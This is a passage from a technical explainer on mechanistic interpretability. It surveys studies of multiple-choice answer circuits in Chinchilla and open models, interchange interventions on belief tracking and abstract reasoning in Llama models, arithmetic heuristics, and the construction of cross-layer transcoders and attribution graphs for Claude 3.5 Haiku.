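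The OV part behaves differently from the QK part. The researchers kept the full values in every test with changed labels, because three-dimensional values fitted to A, B, C and D worked poorly with other labels. This would be expected if the values encode the letter's identity. A head that raises the logit of "B" needs to carry something specific to "B", and directions fitted to four letters would match a fifth only by chance.

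### The heads as pseudocode

Lieberum and colleagues then tried to write down what a correct letter head does as a short program, in keeping with the field's ambition to turn networks into readable code. At the final token, their program does the following:

1. It computes `item_nums` from the residual stream. These are the keys.
2. It computes `correct_item_num` from the residual stream at the final token. This is the query.
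3. It selects the position where the two have the largest dot product.
4. It computes `token_identities` from the residual stream. These are the values.
5. It raises the logit of the token found at the selected position. This is the work of the output matrix.

The researchers acknowledge that this is essentially the standard attention calculation with descriptive names attached. The explanation therefore depends entirely on the names being accurate, and the experiments support them only as a first approximation.

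The name `item_nums` is the most misleading, because the second item's key depends on its label. The key's direction is similar whether the label is B, Y or 2, but the vector is shorter for random letters and shorter still for numbers. `correct_item_num` suggests a single settled number, but the queries are scattered, and some content gatherers split their attention between two options. `token_identities` suggests that the head could output any label it reads. The researchers think this may be false, because each head's OV matrix has rank 128, which limits how many different tokens the head can promote.

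The third step also simplifies by choosing a single position. A real head divides its attention across positions by softmax, and how sharply it does so depends on the vector lengths that the code leaves out. The program also omits the average query's suspected role of restricting attention to labels.

These omissions would matter most on unusual inputs, such as the researchers' example of options labelled 1, 2, C and D. According to the program, the head would treat these labels like any other list. The real head might favour C and D, because the familiar letters have longer keys, but the outcome depends on the relative positions of all the keys and the query, so it cannot be predicted from the code. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that code-like descriptions may suit a coarse account of a whole circuit, but that a detailed account of one head probably has to use linear algebra.

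Nanda said informally that the representation "kind of" tracked an item's place in the list but was "pretty messy". He guessed that such features are messy in models of every size. If so, researchers could study this messiness in small models, where experiments run much faster. He said the project had made him slightly more optimistic about doing that.

### Place and letter in smaller models

Later studies of open models have mostly supported the idea that models track an option's place in the list, though the models differ in how they convert that place into a letter.

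Wiegreffe and colleagues changed the answer labels in prompts to three models, Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. When they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen initially gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which did not appear in the prompt. Olmo switched abruptly to the correct symbols only at layer 29 of 32, and Qwen at layer 23 of 28. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the probability of A, B, C and D stayed negligible.

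Activation patching in Olmo also separated the answer's position from its label. When the two prompts used the same labels but put the answer in different positions, the decisive layer was 24, due to a single attention head. When the answer stayed in the same position but the labels changed from letters to numbers, the decisive layer was 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's position and layer 29 the symbol found there. That resembles the division in Chinchilla between a query for the Nth item and a value for the letter, but in Olmo the two parts fall in different layers.

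Most of the models Wiegreffe and colleagues tested could also handle numbered options, unlike Chinchilla. The results are not directly comparable, because their prompts included three solved examples with the same kind of labels and Chinchilla's included none. The examples may have shown the models which symbols to expect.

Wong and colleagues also separated an option's place in the list from its letter by shuffling the letters, in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On 100 simple questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?", they applied principal component analysis, a close relative of SVD, to the residual stream at each label. In Llama, the arrangement of the labels mostly followed list order. In Qwen, shuffling changed the arrangement substantially, which suggests that the model mixes an option's place in the list with its letter's place in the alphabet. If Chinchilla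 does the same, the half-general, half-specific result for random letters would be unsurprising.

Wong and colleagues also found that the points for each label separated further by whether the previous option was correct. So the residual stream at a label can record something about earlier answers, at least in these smaller models. Lieberum and colleagues had speculated that their heads' keys contain no such record. Both can be true, since a head's key matrix selects only part of the residual stream.

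Other head-level studies give mixed support. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes "select-and-copy" heads, which choose an option's label by the meaning of the options, not their order. It measures this by comparing a head's query and key before the model adjusts them for their positions in the text. The Chinchilla heads could fit this description if their query reflects the content of the answer, but that content would have to be converted into a position in the list to identify the label. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) studied Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Four heads ranked among the ten most selective for every set of labels tested, but even their attention varied with the labels. This agrees with the Chinchilla finding that the choice of symbols affects how well the heads select.

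### Marking an option as correct

Work on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests a different kind of key. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) breaks attention scores down into contributions from pairs of learned features, one on the query side and one on the key side. One prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads that carry the answer forward respond to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. They tend to attend to correct answers at all times, but more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

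The researchers tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, and the model's answer changed accordingly. They could not fully explain how the model computes these features. The graph suggested that the model's representations of 1945 and of the end of the war contribute, but error nodes, which hold whatever the learned features fail to capture, obscured what other tokens contributed.

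In the Chinchilla analysis, this mechanism would fall mostly under *q*_μ · *k*_δ, because the query is much the same on every multiple-choice question and the key indicates which option is correct. Lieberum and colleagues found that term uninformative. The two results need not conflict, because the heads read from different places. Kamath and colleagues intervened on tokens from the text of an option up to the start of the next option's text, whereas Chinchilla's correct letter heads read the label in front of the option. The Haiku heads may be closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers, but Lieberum and colleagues applied the four-term split only to the correct letter heads.

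Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, report the same pairing of features in Haiku on 129 two-option questions, all of which the model answers correctly under normal conditions. They present the work as preliminary, comparable to results shared at a lab meeting.

Wong and colleagues found causal evidence of a similar mark in their two smaller models. They trained a classifier to find the direction, at the line break after each option, that best predicts whether the option is correct. They then edited only that direction, giving a wrong option the value of a correct one and the correct option the value of a wrong one. This moved the logit of the wrong option's letter toward its level on a prompt where that letter was the answer, covering 75–87% of the gap in Llama-3.2-3B and 38–45% in Qwen3-8B. These models therefore use a mark on each option, even though editing the signal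 for the overall winner after the last option had almost no effect. Wong and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the difference between the two results, because the edits changed different numbers of dimensions.

A mark of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* gives the example of a question asking which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors. When the model reads the first option, it cannot yet tell whether that option is correct, because the answer depends on the second. The paper allows that models may still use such a feature where they can, alongside another mechanism. Evidence that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct uses nearly the same final heads when the question follows the options also favours a mechanism that does not need the mark.

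## Tests of intermediate variables in large open-weight models

Lieberum and colleagues wrote their pseudocode for Chinchilla's correct letter heads after studying the heads, and some of its variable names, such as `item_nums`, described the activations only loosely. Several groups working on open-weight models have since written the algorithm first, named its intermediate variables, and then tested whether the model stores each variable where the algorithm requires it.

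### Interchange interventions

The usual test is the interchange intervention. The researcher starts with an algorithm that solves the task in steps and a claim about where the model stores the result of one step. For example, the residual stream at the last token might hold a variable *V* after layer 40. The researcher then chooses two prompts, an original and a counterfactual, on which *V* has different values.

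The next step is to make the same change in the algorithm and in the model. In the algorithm, the researcher processes the original prompt but sets *V* to its value on the counterfactual prompt, and notes the answer. In the model, the researcher processes the original prompt but replaces the vector at the claimed location with the one saved from the counterfactual prompt. The claim passes if the answers match:

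model(*o*; *h* ← *h*(*c*)) = algorithm(*o*; *V* ← *V*(*c*))

Here *o* is the original prompt, *c* is the counterfactual prompt and *h* is the vector at the claimed location. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the two sides match.

The intervention on the model is ordinary activation patching, but here the algorithm predicts a specific new answer, which may be one that neither prompt would normally produce. Prakash and colleagues built such a case for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The pair of prompts below is a shortened adaptation of their example.

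| Prompt | Story | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bob fills a bottle with beer. Then Carla fills a cup with coffee. | What does Carla believe the cup contains? | coffee |
| Counterfactual | Carla fills a cup with tea. Then Bob fills a bottle with water. | What does Carla believe the cup contains? | tea |

According to the hypothesis, the model first identifies the correct drink by its order of mention and only later retrieves the word. Prakash and colleagues call the marker for order of mention an ordering ID. The answer's ordering ID is "second" in the original prompt and "first" in the counterfactual.

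The researchers copied the residual-stream vector at the last token, the colon after "Answer", from the counterfactual run into the original run. If that vector holds nothing about the answer yet, the model should still answer "coffee". If it holds the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it holds the ordering ID "first", the model should retrieve the first drink in the original story and answer "beer". "Beer" is not the correct answer to either prompt and does not appear in the counterfactual story, so the word cannot have come from the copied vector.

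The model, which has 80 layers, consistently answered "beer" when the researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52. When they patched layers after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 prompt pairs. The model therefore seems to replace the ordering ID with the word between layers 52 and 56. Damage from the patch would be unlikely to produce the predicted drink so regularly, though it could explain a wrong answer.

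A full residual-stream vector holds many things besides the variable under test, so the researchers also tried to isolate the part that matters. They collected vectors from 500 samples and used SVD to find the main directions in them. They then trained a mask to select the directions whose replacement most raised the logit of the predicted answer, with a penalty for selecting many. If *P* is the projection onto the selected directions, the patched vector is

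*h*_new = *P h*_c + (*I* − *P*) *h*_o

where *h*_c and *h*_o are the counterfactual and original vectors and *I* is the identity matrix. The selected directions come from the counterfactual run and everything else stays as it was. Lieberum and colleagues had avoided this kind of direct search for fear of overfitting. Prakash and colleagues trained each mask on 80 pairs and used another 80 for validation, and in the drinks experiment the subspace reproduced both the "beer" and the "tea" results.

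### Tracking beliefs in Llama 3 70B

The drinks experiment tests the last part of a longer algorithm for answering questions about what characters believe. To find the algorithm, Prakash and colleagues first traced information coarsely. In one trace, the question asked about Bob but the story featured David, so the model answered "unknown". When the researchers copied in the vector for Bob's name from a story that did include him, the answer changed to "beer". By repeating this for objects and drinks, they found that information about the character and the object reaches the last token in earlier layers than the drink does.

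Their explanation uses an operation they call a lookback, in which the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the payload, which is content that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token, where an attention head forms its query from it. The query matches the key formed from the address, so the head copies the payload to the later token.

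For the original prompt in the table, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The model marks Bob, the bottle and beer as the first character, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and coffee as the second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores an address made of "second character, second object" beside the payload "second drink".
3. At the last token, it builds a pointer from the question, which asks about the second character and the second object. The pointer matches the address, and an attention head fetches "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
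4. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the ordering ID stored at "coffee", and an attention head fetches the word. This is the answer lookback.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that training might produce this arrangement because a model processes a story before the question. It cannot prepare an answer to every possible question, but it can store addresses with the facts and use them to retrieve the facts later. Chinchilla's circuit also seems to select an item in a list before it retrieves the item's letter.

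To test the binding lookback, the researchers changed only the order of the two story sentences, so "beer" was the first drink in the original and the second in the counterfactual. They replaced the vector at each drink with the vector for the same word from the other story. Each position kept its word, but "beer" now carried the address "second character, second object". The question still pointed to that address, so under the algorithm the answer should change from "coffee" to "beer". It did so most reliably when they patched layers 33 to 38. Patching earlier layers did not have the predicted effect, as expected if the vectors there hold the words but not yet the addresses.

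To find the source of the ordering IDs, the researchers first patched the vectors at the characters and objects. The answer stayed the same, as expected if these tokens supply both the address and the pointer, because the patch changes both copies and they still match. The researchers then repeated the patch while holding the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed. With patches at layers 20 to 34, the model now gave the other drink. Without this second experiment, they could have wrongly concluded that the model does not use the ordering IDs at the characters and objects.

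Other stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", so that Bob should know what is in Carla's cup. The researchers took a story in which the character could not see the action and tried to change the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the visibility sentence alone worked at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone worked only after layer 31. Neither worked alone at layers 24 to 31, but patching both worked from layer 10 onwards. The researchers attribute this gap to a third lookback. In their account, patching only one site at these layers leaves a pointer from one story and an address from the other, which do not match.

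It is unclear what this third lookback fetches. When Prakash and colleagues blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences, the intervention accuracy fell. They speculate that the payload is the ordering ID of the character being watched, but say they cannot determine this from stories with two characters.

### How far the belief result extends

The stories come from CausalToM, a dataset the researchers built for these experiments. It has four templates, filled from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states such as the contents of a cup. The prompt tells the model to use only what the character did or saw, and to answer "unknown" otherwise. Llama-3-70B-Instruct correctly answered about 95% of the questions without visibility sentences and 92% of those with them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answered 35% and 9%. The interventions use only prompts that the model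 answers correctly, so they do not show what goes wrong on the others.

To see whether the mechanism holds beyond these templates, the researchers repeated some of the tests on BigToM, an existing benchmark with more varied stories. The layer ranges were similar.

| Vectors replaced | Variable tested | Layers in CausalToM | Layers in BigToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects, with drinks held fixed | Source of the ordering IDs | 20–34 | Not reported |
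| Drinks | Address and payload of the binding lookback | 33–38 | Not reported |
| Last token | Ordering ID of the answer | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Last token | The answer word | After 56 | After 59 |
| Visibility sentence | Source of the visibility information | 10–23 | Up to 17 |
| Question and answer tokens | Payload of the visibility lookback | After 31 | After 26 |

The subspaces did not transfer between the datasets. In both, the last token holds the ordering ID of the answer, but in significantly different directions of the residual stream. Either Llama stores the same kind of information differently in different contexts, or the search found directions that suit only one dataset. Prakash and colleagues leave this open and call the BigToM evidence preliminary, because its stories do not allow all the controlled changes.

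They also repeated the CausalToM tests on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, again with 80 samples per experiment, and found the same mechanism. The 405B model is the largest in any of these studies. Computing limits ruled out the subspace tests on both models, so the 405B result shows which whole vectors carry the variables but does not separate the variables from the vectors' other contents. When stories had three characters, three objects and three drinks, all three models could answer without visibility sentences, but none did so consistently with them. The researchers examined the internals for the three-character case only in the 14B model.

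Every result in the table comes from an intervention. The evidence about which attention heads perform the lookbacks is weaker, because the researchers compared weights without testing what happens when a head is changed. They measured how strongly each head's query weights read from the subspace that holds the pointer, and how strongly its value weights read from the subspace that holds the answer word. Heads in the later layers stood out, which fits the algorithm.

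The word "belief" also covers two rather different tasks, depending on whether visibility sentences are present. Without them, the model mostly has to keep track of which character filled which container. The published pseudocode for this case has no branch for a question that matches neither character's container, so it does not explain how the model reaches the answer "unknown".

### Abstract rules in Llama 3 70B

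*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama 3 70B continues a pattern of words. Each prompt shows two complete examples of a rule and the start of a third. The rule is either ABA, where the third word repeats the first, or ABB, where it repeats the second. The words are random English tokens, so the model cannot rely on associations between them. Llama 3 70B completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

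The hypothesized mechanism has three stages. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers identify each word's role, such as A or B. Symbolic induction heads in middle layers predict the next word's role from the earlier examples. Retrieval heads in later layers then find the word that fills that role.

The key experiment uses two prompts that have the same correct answer but follow different rules. For instance:

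- Prompt 1 (ABA): "cat door cat", "moon chair moon", "lamp river …"
- Prompt 2 (ABB): "door cat cat", "chair moon moon", "river lamp …"

The next word is "lamp" in both prompts. Suppose the researcher copies a head's output at the last token from prompt 2 into prompt 1. If the head carries the word "lamp", the model's answer stays the same. If it carries the role B, the model should look up the second word of the unfinished example in prompt 1 and answer "river". As with "beer", this answer is wrong for both original prompts.

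Yang and colleagues scored each head by how far patching it moved the logits from "lamp" towards "river". At the last token, a small set of heads in the middle layers had this effect. At the final word of each complete example, the heads that had it were in the early layers. That word is "cat" in the first example of both prompts, but it repeats the first word in one prompt and the second word in the other. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the two words of the unfinished example, so that patching a head that carries the actual word would change the answer. Those heads were in later layers.

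These patching scores come from 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly. The researchers then disabled the heads of each type in order of their scores on 20 separate prompts, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

The rest of the account relies on observation. The average attention patterns of the ten highest-scoring heads of each type largely matched the hypothesis. Symbol abstraction heads attend from the third word of an example to the word it repeats, symbolic induction heads attend from the last token to the final words of the earlier examples, and retrieval heads attend to the word that comes next. The researchers patched attention blocks and single heads but not the paths between them, so the claim that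 each stage feeds the next depends on the order of the layers and on how well the attention patterns fit together.

The variables are also not fully abstract. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts that varied words and roles independently. The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were most similar when the role was the same, but they were also somewhat similar when only the word was the same. The researchers conclude that the model probably implements an approximate version of the three stages, and suggest that the remaining word information might explain why language models reason better about some content than about other content.

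With only two rules, it is hard to tell what the middle heads represent. The next word always has role A under ABA and role B under ABB, so "the next word has role B" and "this prompt follows the ABB rule" predict the same result in every patch. Another measurement in the paper makes the second reading plausible. The scores of the symbolic induction heads correlate (*r* = 0.82) with a measure of how much each head contributes to function vectors, which are activations that represent the task a model has inferred from examples. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the two sets of heads are essentially the same, and that function vectors may arise from induction over abstract variables. The correlation with ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current word and predict whatever followed it, was only 0.13.

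Yang and colleagues argue that solving this task reliably is already strong evidence for some form of symbol processing. However, a follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), found that networks trained from scratch on a similar task, with small vocabularies and few rules, first solved it from simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only with further training. Such a shortcut is less likely in Llama, whose vocabulary is very large, but a correct answer alone does not identify the mechanism.

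### Propositional logic in Gemma 2 27B

*A Implies B* (2024), from Purdue University and Google, covers the models Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. Each prompt gives a few solved examples, then rules, facts and a question. For instance, the rules might be "P or Q implies R" and "S implies T", and the facts that P is true, Q is false and S is true. The model should write a short proof that starts from "P is true" if the question is about R, or from "S is true" if it is about T.

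The researchers concentrated on the first word of the proof, because the model must have found the right rule and the right fact before it can write that word. Changing the question from R to T changes the first word from P to S. They patched attention heads between two such prompts and measured how far the answer moved. In all three models they describe the same four kinds of head:

- Rule-locating heads attend from the letter in the question to the rule about that letter.
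- Rule-moving heads carry this information to the end of the prompt.
- Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant facts.
- Decision heads attend to the letter that should begin the proof.

The evidence is most complete for the 9B model. The researchers let 13 heads respond normally to a prompt and held all other heads at their values from the counterfactual prompt. The 13 heads recovered 94% of the normal difference between the logits of the two possible answers. When the researchers removed any one of the four kinds of head, the figure was 17% or lower, and in most cases negative, meaning the model favoured the counterfactual answer. An equivalent circuit in Mistral-7B recovered 98%. This test of sufficiency is stricter than that of Yang and colleagues, who called their heads sufficient because patching them changed the answer as predicted.

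The researchers also tested individual kinds of head. To check the rule-locating heads in the 9B model, they swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, and then replaced only the keys in the rules section with those from the swapped prompt. A head that finds a rule by its key should now attend to the wrong rule, moving the model towards the wrong answer. The rule-locating heads had the largest effect. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the researchers also patched heads at a later point in the proof, where the model has stated the fact and must now write out the rule. The rule-locating and decision heads mattered at that point too.

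The researchers analyzed the 27B model only partially, which they attribute to limited computing resources. They located the important heads by changing the question, as before, and assigned most of them to the four kinds because their attention patterns resembled those in the 9B model. They report no sufficiency test. They give inconsistent figures for the model's accuracy, 86% in the main text and nearly perfect in an appendix.

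One new finding in the 27B model was a set of logical-operator heads. In the example above, P is true and Q is false. If the rule is "P or Q implies R", the proof should begin with P, because one true premise is enough. If the rule is "P and Q implies R", it should begin with Q, because one false premise means the rule does not apply. The researchers changed only the operator and looked for heads whose outputs moved the answer from one letter to the other. Among them were two heads in layer 23 that attend to "and" or "or" in the relevant rule. Path patching showed that these heads directly affect the decision heads. Two earlier heads feed into the layer 23 heads, and the researchers suspect that they pass on which operator the rule contains, but did not confirm it.

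They also found that several fact-processing heads in the 27B model affect the logits directly, whereas those in the 9B model act mostly through the decision heads. They see this as a sign that the larger model works more in parallel. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because they tested the 27B model on rules with "and" and "or" but the smaller models only on rules with "or", a task that does not require heads that distinguish the two operators.

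The paper also describes the models as lazy reasoners, which do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question. The main experiment is poorly suited to showing this because its two prompts are identical up to the letter in the question. Every activation before that letter is therefore the same in both, so patching between them cannot detect any work the model does while reading the rules. The sufficiency test has the same limit, because the replacement activations before that letter are identical to the originals. The researchers acknowledge that their circuit includes only parts that respond to the question, and that they did not study how the model builds its representations of the rules and facts.

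### What produces a confirmed variable

A successful interchange intervention shows that a location holds the value of a variable and that later layers use it. It does not show how the model calculated that value, because the patched vector is copied from another prompt after the calculation is done. In the belief study, for example, the experiments show that Llama represents Carla as the second character, but not how it determines that she is second. It might count the names. In CausalToM's template without visibility sentences, it might instead infer the order from the wording, since the second sentence begins with "Then" and refers to "another" container. Both methods would produce the same ordering ID and the same result under patching.

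If a researcher patched the last token of one addition prompt with the vector from another, and the model then output the second prompt's sum, this would confirm that the vector holds the answer. It would not show whether the model adds digit by digit and carries or has memorised a table of sums.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models, including Llama 3 70B, compute the answers to arithmetic problems. They give detailed figures for Llama 3 8B and report similar results for the others. In the 8B model, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last token, where MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer are enough for most of this computation for any one operator. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. In "226 − 68 =", one is active because the answer lies between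 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first operand. Together, these small contributions make 158 the most likely answer.

The researchers call this a bag of heuristics and tested it by disabling neurons. When they removed all the neurons of one heuristic type in the 8B model, accuracy on the prompts to which the heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. The remaining heuristics still supported the correct answer. Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to a given prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from heuristics that did not apply. They report this second result across model sizes.

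Their explanation also has gaps. The researchers defined the heuristic types from activation patterns, and they counted a neuron as an example of a type if its strongest prompts had an overlap of more than 0.6 with the expected ones. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons in the 8B model fit at least one type, and the researchers found no pattern in the rest. The prompts contain only two operands, and the models treat each number as a single token. A model that splits numbers into digits might calculate differently.

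## How an attribution graph is built for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Nikankin and colleagues could describe most of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B because they only studied what each one does on arithmetic prompts. On ordinary text, neurons and attention heads often have several unrelated roles, so Ameisen and colleagues wanted units that keep one meaning wherever they are active. They also tested a simpler method, keeping the neurons but setting weak activations to zero, because a neuron's strongest activations are usually the easiest to interpret. This damaged the model's behaviour much more than replacing the neurons with learned features did.

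The attribution graph method was developed mainly on a small 18-layer research model. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory example is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, as a person probably would, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data. Either way, it would output "Austin". The method succeeded on this example, but the researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

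### Learning the features

The features come from a transcoder, which is trained to imitate the model's MLPs. Many interpretability studies instead use a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a set of activations from a few features. Those features show what a model represents at one point but not how the model computes it, because a non-linear MLP still lies between the features of one layer and those of the next. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features replace the MLP's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits through MLPs.

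Ameisen and colleagues extended this approach with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. In a three-layer model, a feature in layer 1 would help reconstruct all three MLP outputs, and a feature in layer 3 only the last.

The CLT computes its feature activations at layer ℓ with an encoder matrix *E*_ℓ:

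*a*_ℓ = JumpReLU(*E*_ℓ *x*_ℓ)

Here *x*_ℓ is the residual stream and *a*_ℓ is the list of activations. Each row of *E*_ℓ is one feature's encoder vector, and its dot product with the residual stream is the feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU keeps the pre-activation if it is above the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

The CLT then estimates the output of the MLP at layer ℓ by adding up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

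*ŷ*_ℓ = *D*_1→ℓ *a*_1 + *D*_2→ℓ *a*_2 + … + *D*_ℓ→ℓ *a*_ℓ

The matrix *D*_k→ℓ holds the decoder vectors that features in layer *k* use to write to the MLP output at layer ℓ. Each feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to.

The researchers train all the layers together to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖*ŷ*_ℓ − *y*_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(*c* ‖*d*_i‖ *a*_i)

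The reconstruction part is the squared difference between the CLT's estimate and the true MLP output *y*_ℓ, summed over layers. The sparsity part adds a penalty of λ tanh(*c*‖*d*_i‖*a*_i) for every active feature *i*, where *a*_i is its activation, *d*_i is all its decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and *c* are constants chosen by the researchers. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty depends more on whether a feature is active than on how strongly. If *c*‖*d*_i‖ is 1, the penalty is 0.76λ for an activation of 1 and almost exactly λ for an activation of 10. Without ‖*d*_i‖ in the formula, training could reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the decoder vectors long.

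The graphs are simpler when each feature can write to many layers, because models often repeat the same step across layers. In many models the residual stream grows longer with depth, so information from an early layer fades relative to the rest unless later layers amplify it. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced this to features in layer 1.

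The graph from the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other. If the model really works that way, the CLT's simplification leaves out these interactions.

For Haiku, the researchers trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 30 million features on a mix of pretraining text and the data used to fine-tune the model. The Dallas analysis uses the largest CLT, which has an average of 235 active features at each token. A ten-token prompt, about the length of the Dallas prompt, would therefore activate around 2,350.

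### The replacement model

Once the CLT is trained, the researchers can run Haiku with CLT features in place of its MLPs. At each layer they compute the active features, then replace the MLP's output with the sum of the contributions from features at that layer and earlier ones. The attention heads run as usual. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the term full replacement model.

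The replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. For the small research model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Errors can accumulate across layers, because an error in one layer changes the input to the next and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) was trained only on the original model's activations.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the full version in two ways:

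1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, along with the factors by which it rescales the residual stream. They then hold these fixed.
2. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate.

Suppose an MLP outputs (3.0, 1.0) and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) estimates that output as (2.6, 1.3). The error term is the difference, (0.4, −0.3), and adding it to the estimate restores the true output.

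With these changes, the local replacement model has exactly the same outputs as Haiku on the Dallas prompt. The researchers forced this match, so it is not evidence that the CLT features compute the answer the way Haiku does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. The researchers separately run experiments on the original model to test how similarly the two models respond to interventions, which they call mechanistic faithfulness.

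Because the attention patterns are fixed, the analysis can show that a head moved information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "Dallas".

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph describes how the local replacement model arrives at its output on one prompt. It has four kinds of node:

- Token nodes represent the tokens of the prompt, such as "Dallas".
- Feature nodes represent active CLT features, with a separate node for each position at which a feature is active.
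- Error nodes represent the error terms. They have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains where they come from.
- Output nodes represent the most likely next tokens, such as "Austin". The researchers add them in order of probability until they cover 95% of the total, up to a maximum of ten.

The graph leaves out inactive features by default, even if the answer depends on something having suppressed them.

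An edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* measures the direct effect of one on the other. It is the activation of the source multiplied by a virtual weight:

*A*_s→t = *a*_s × *w*_s→t

The weight is virtual because Haiku does not store it anywhere. It sums the contributions of all routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector that don't pass through an MLP or another feature. A route along the residual stream leaves a decoder vector unchanged. A route through an attention head multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix and by the share of the head's attention that falls on the source position. The attention shares are fixed, so each route is a plain multiplication.

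Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature is active at the token "Dallas" and a "say Austin" feature, which promotes the output "Austin", is active at the last token. One head attends from the last token to "Dallas" with weight 0.6, and its OV matrix maps the "Texas" decoder vector to a vector whose dot product with the "say Austin" encoder vector is 0.5. This head contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the virtual weight between the two features. If a second head contributes 0.2, the virtual weight is 0.5. If the "Texas" feature's activation is 4, the edge weight is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0.

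The pre-activation of a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. The "say Austin" feature might have these:

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Another feature | 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Error node | | | 0.3 |
| **Pre-activation** | | | **3.5** |

If the "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 1, it is active at a pre-activation of 3.5. Setting the "Texas" feature to zero would lower the pre-activation to 1.5, but "say Austin" would still be active. Reversing the "Texas" feature to −4 would change its edge to −2.0 and lower the pre-activation to −0.5, which would switch "say Austin" off. The threshold is the only non-linear step left in the local replacement model.

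The researchers calculate the edges by running one backward pass through the model for each target node, with the non-linear parts held fixed. The computation needed for a graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features.

The part of each virtual weight that runs along the residual stream at a single position is the same on every prompt. These fixed weights could in principle describe a circuit without reference to any prompt, but millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games. Weighting the connections by how often the features are active together gave more sensible lists, but this correction handles inhibition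 poorly. They therefore work mostly with graphs of single prompts.

### Influence and pruning

A node can matter a great deal to the answer without having a strong edge to the output, because it may act through other features. To measure this, the researchers first take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The result is a matrix *A*, in which each row is a target and each column a source. The product *A*² gives the strength of all two-step paths, *A*³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The indirect influence matrix adds them all up:

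*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

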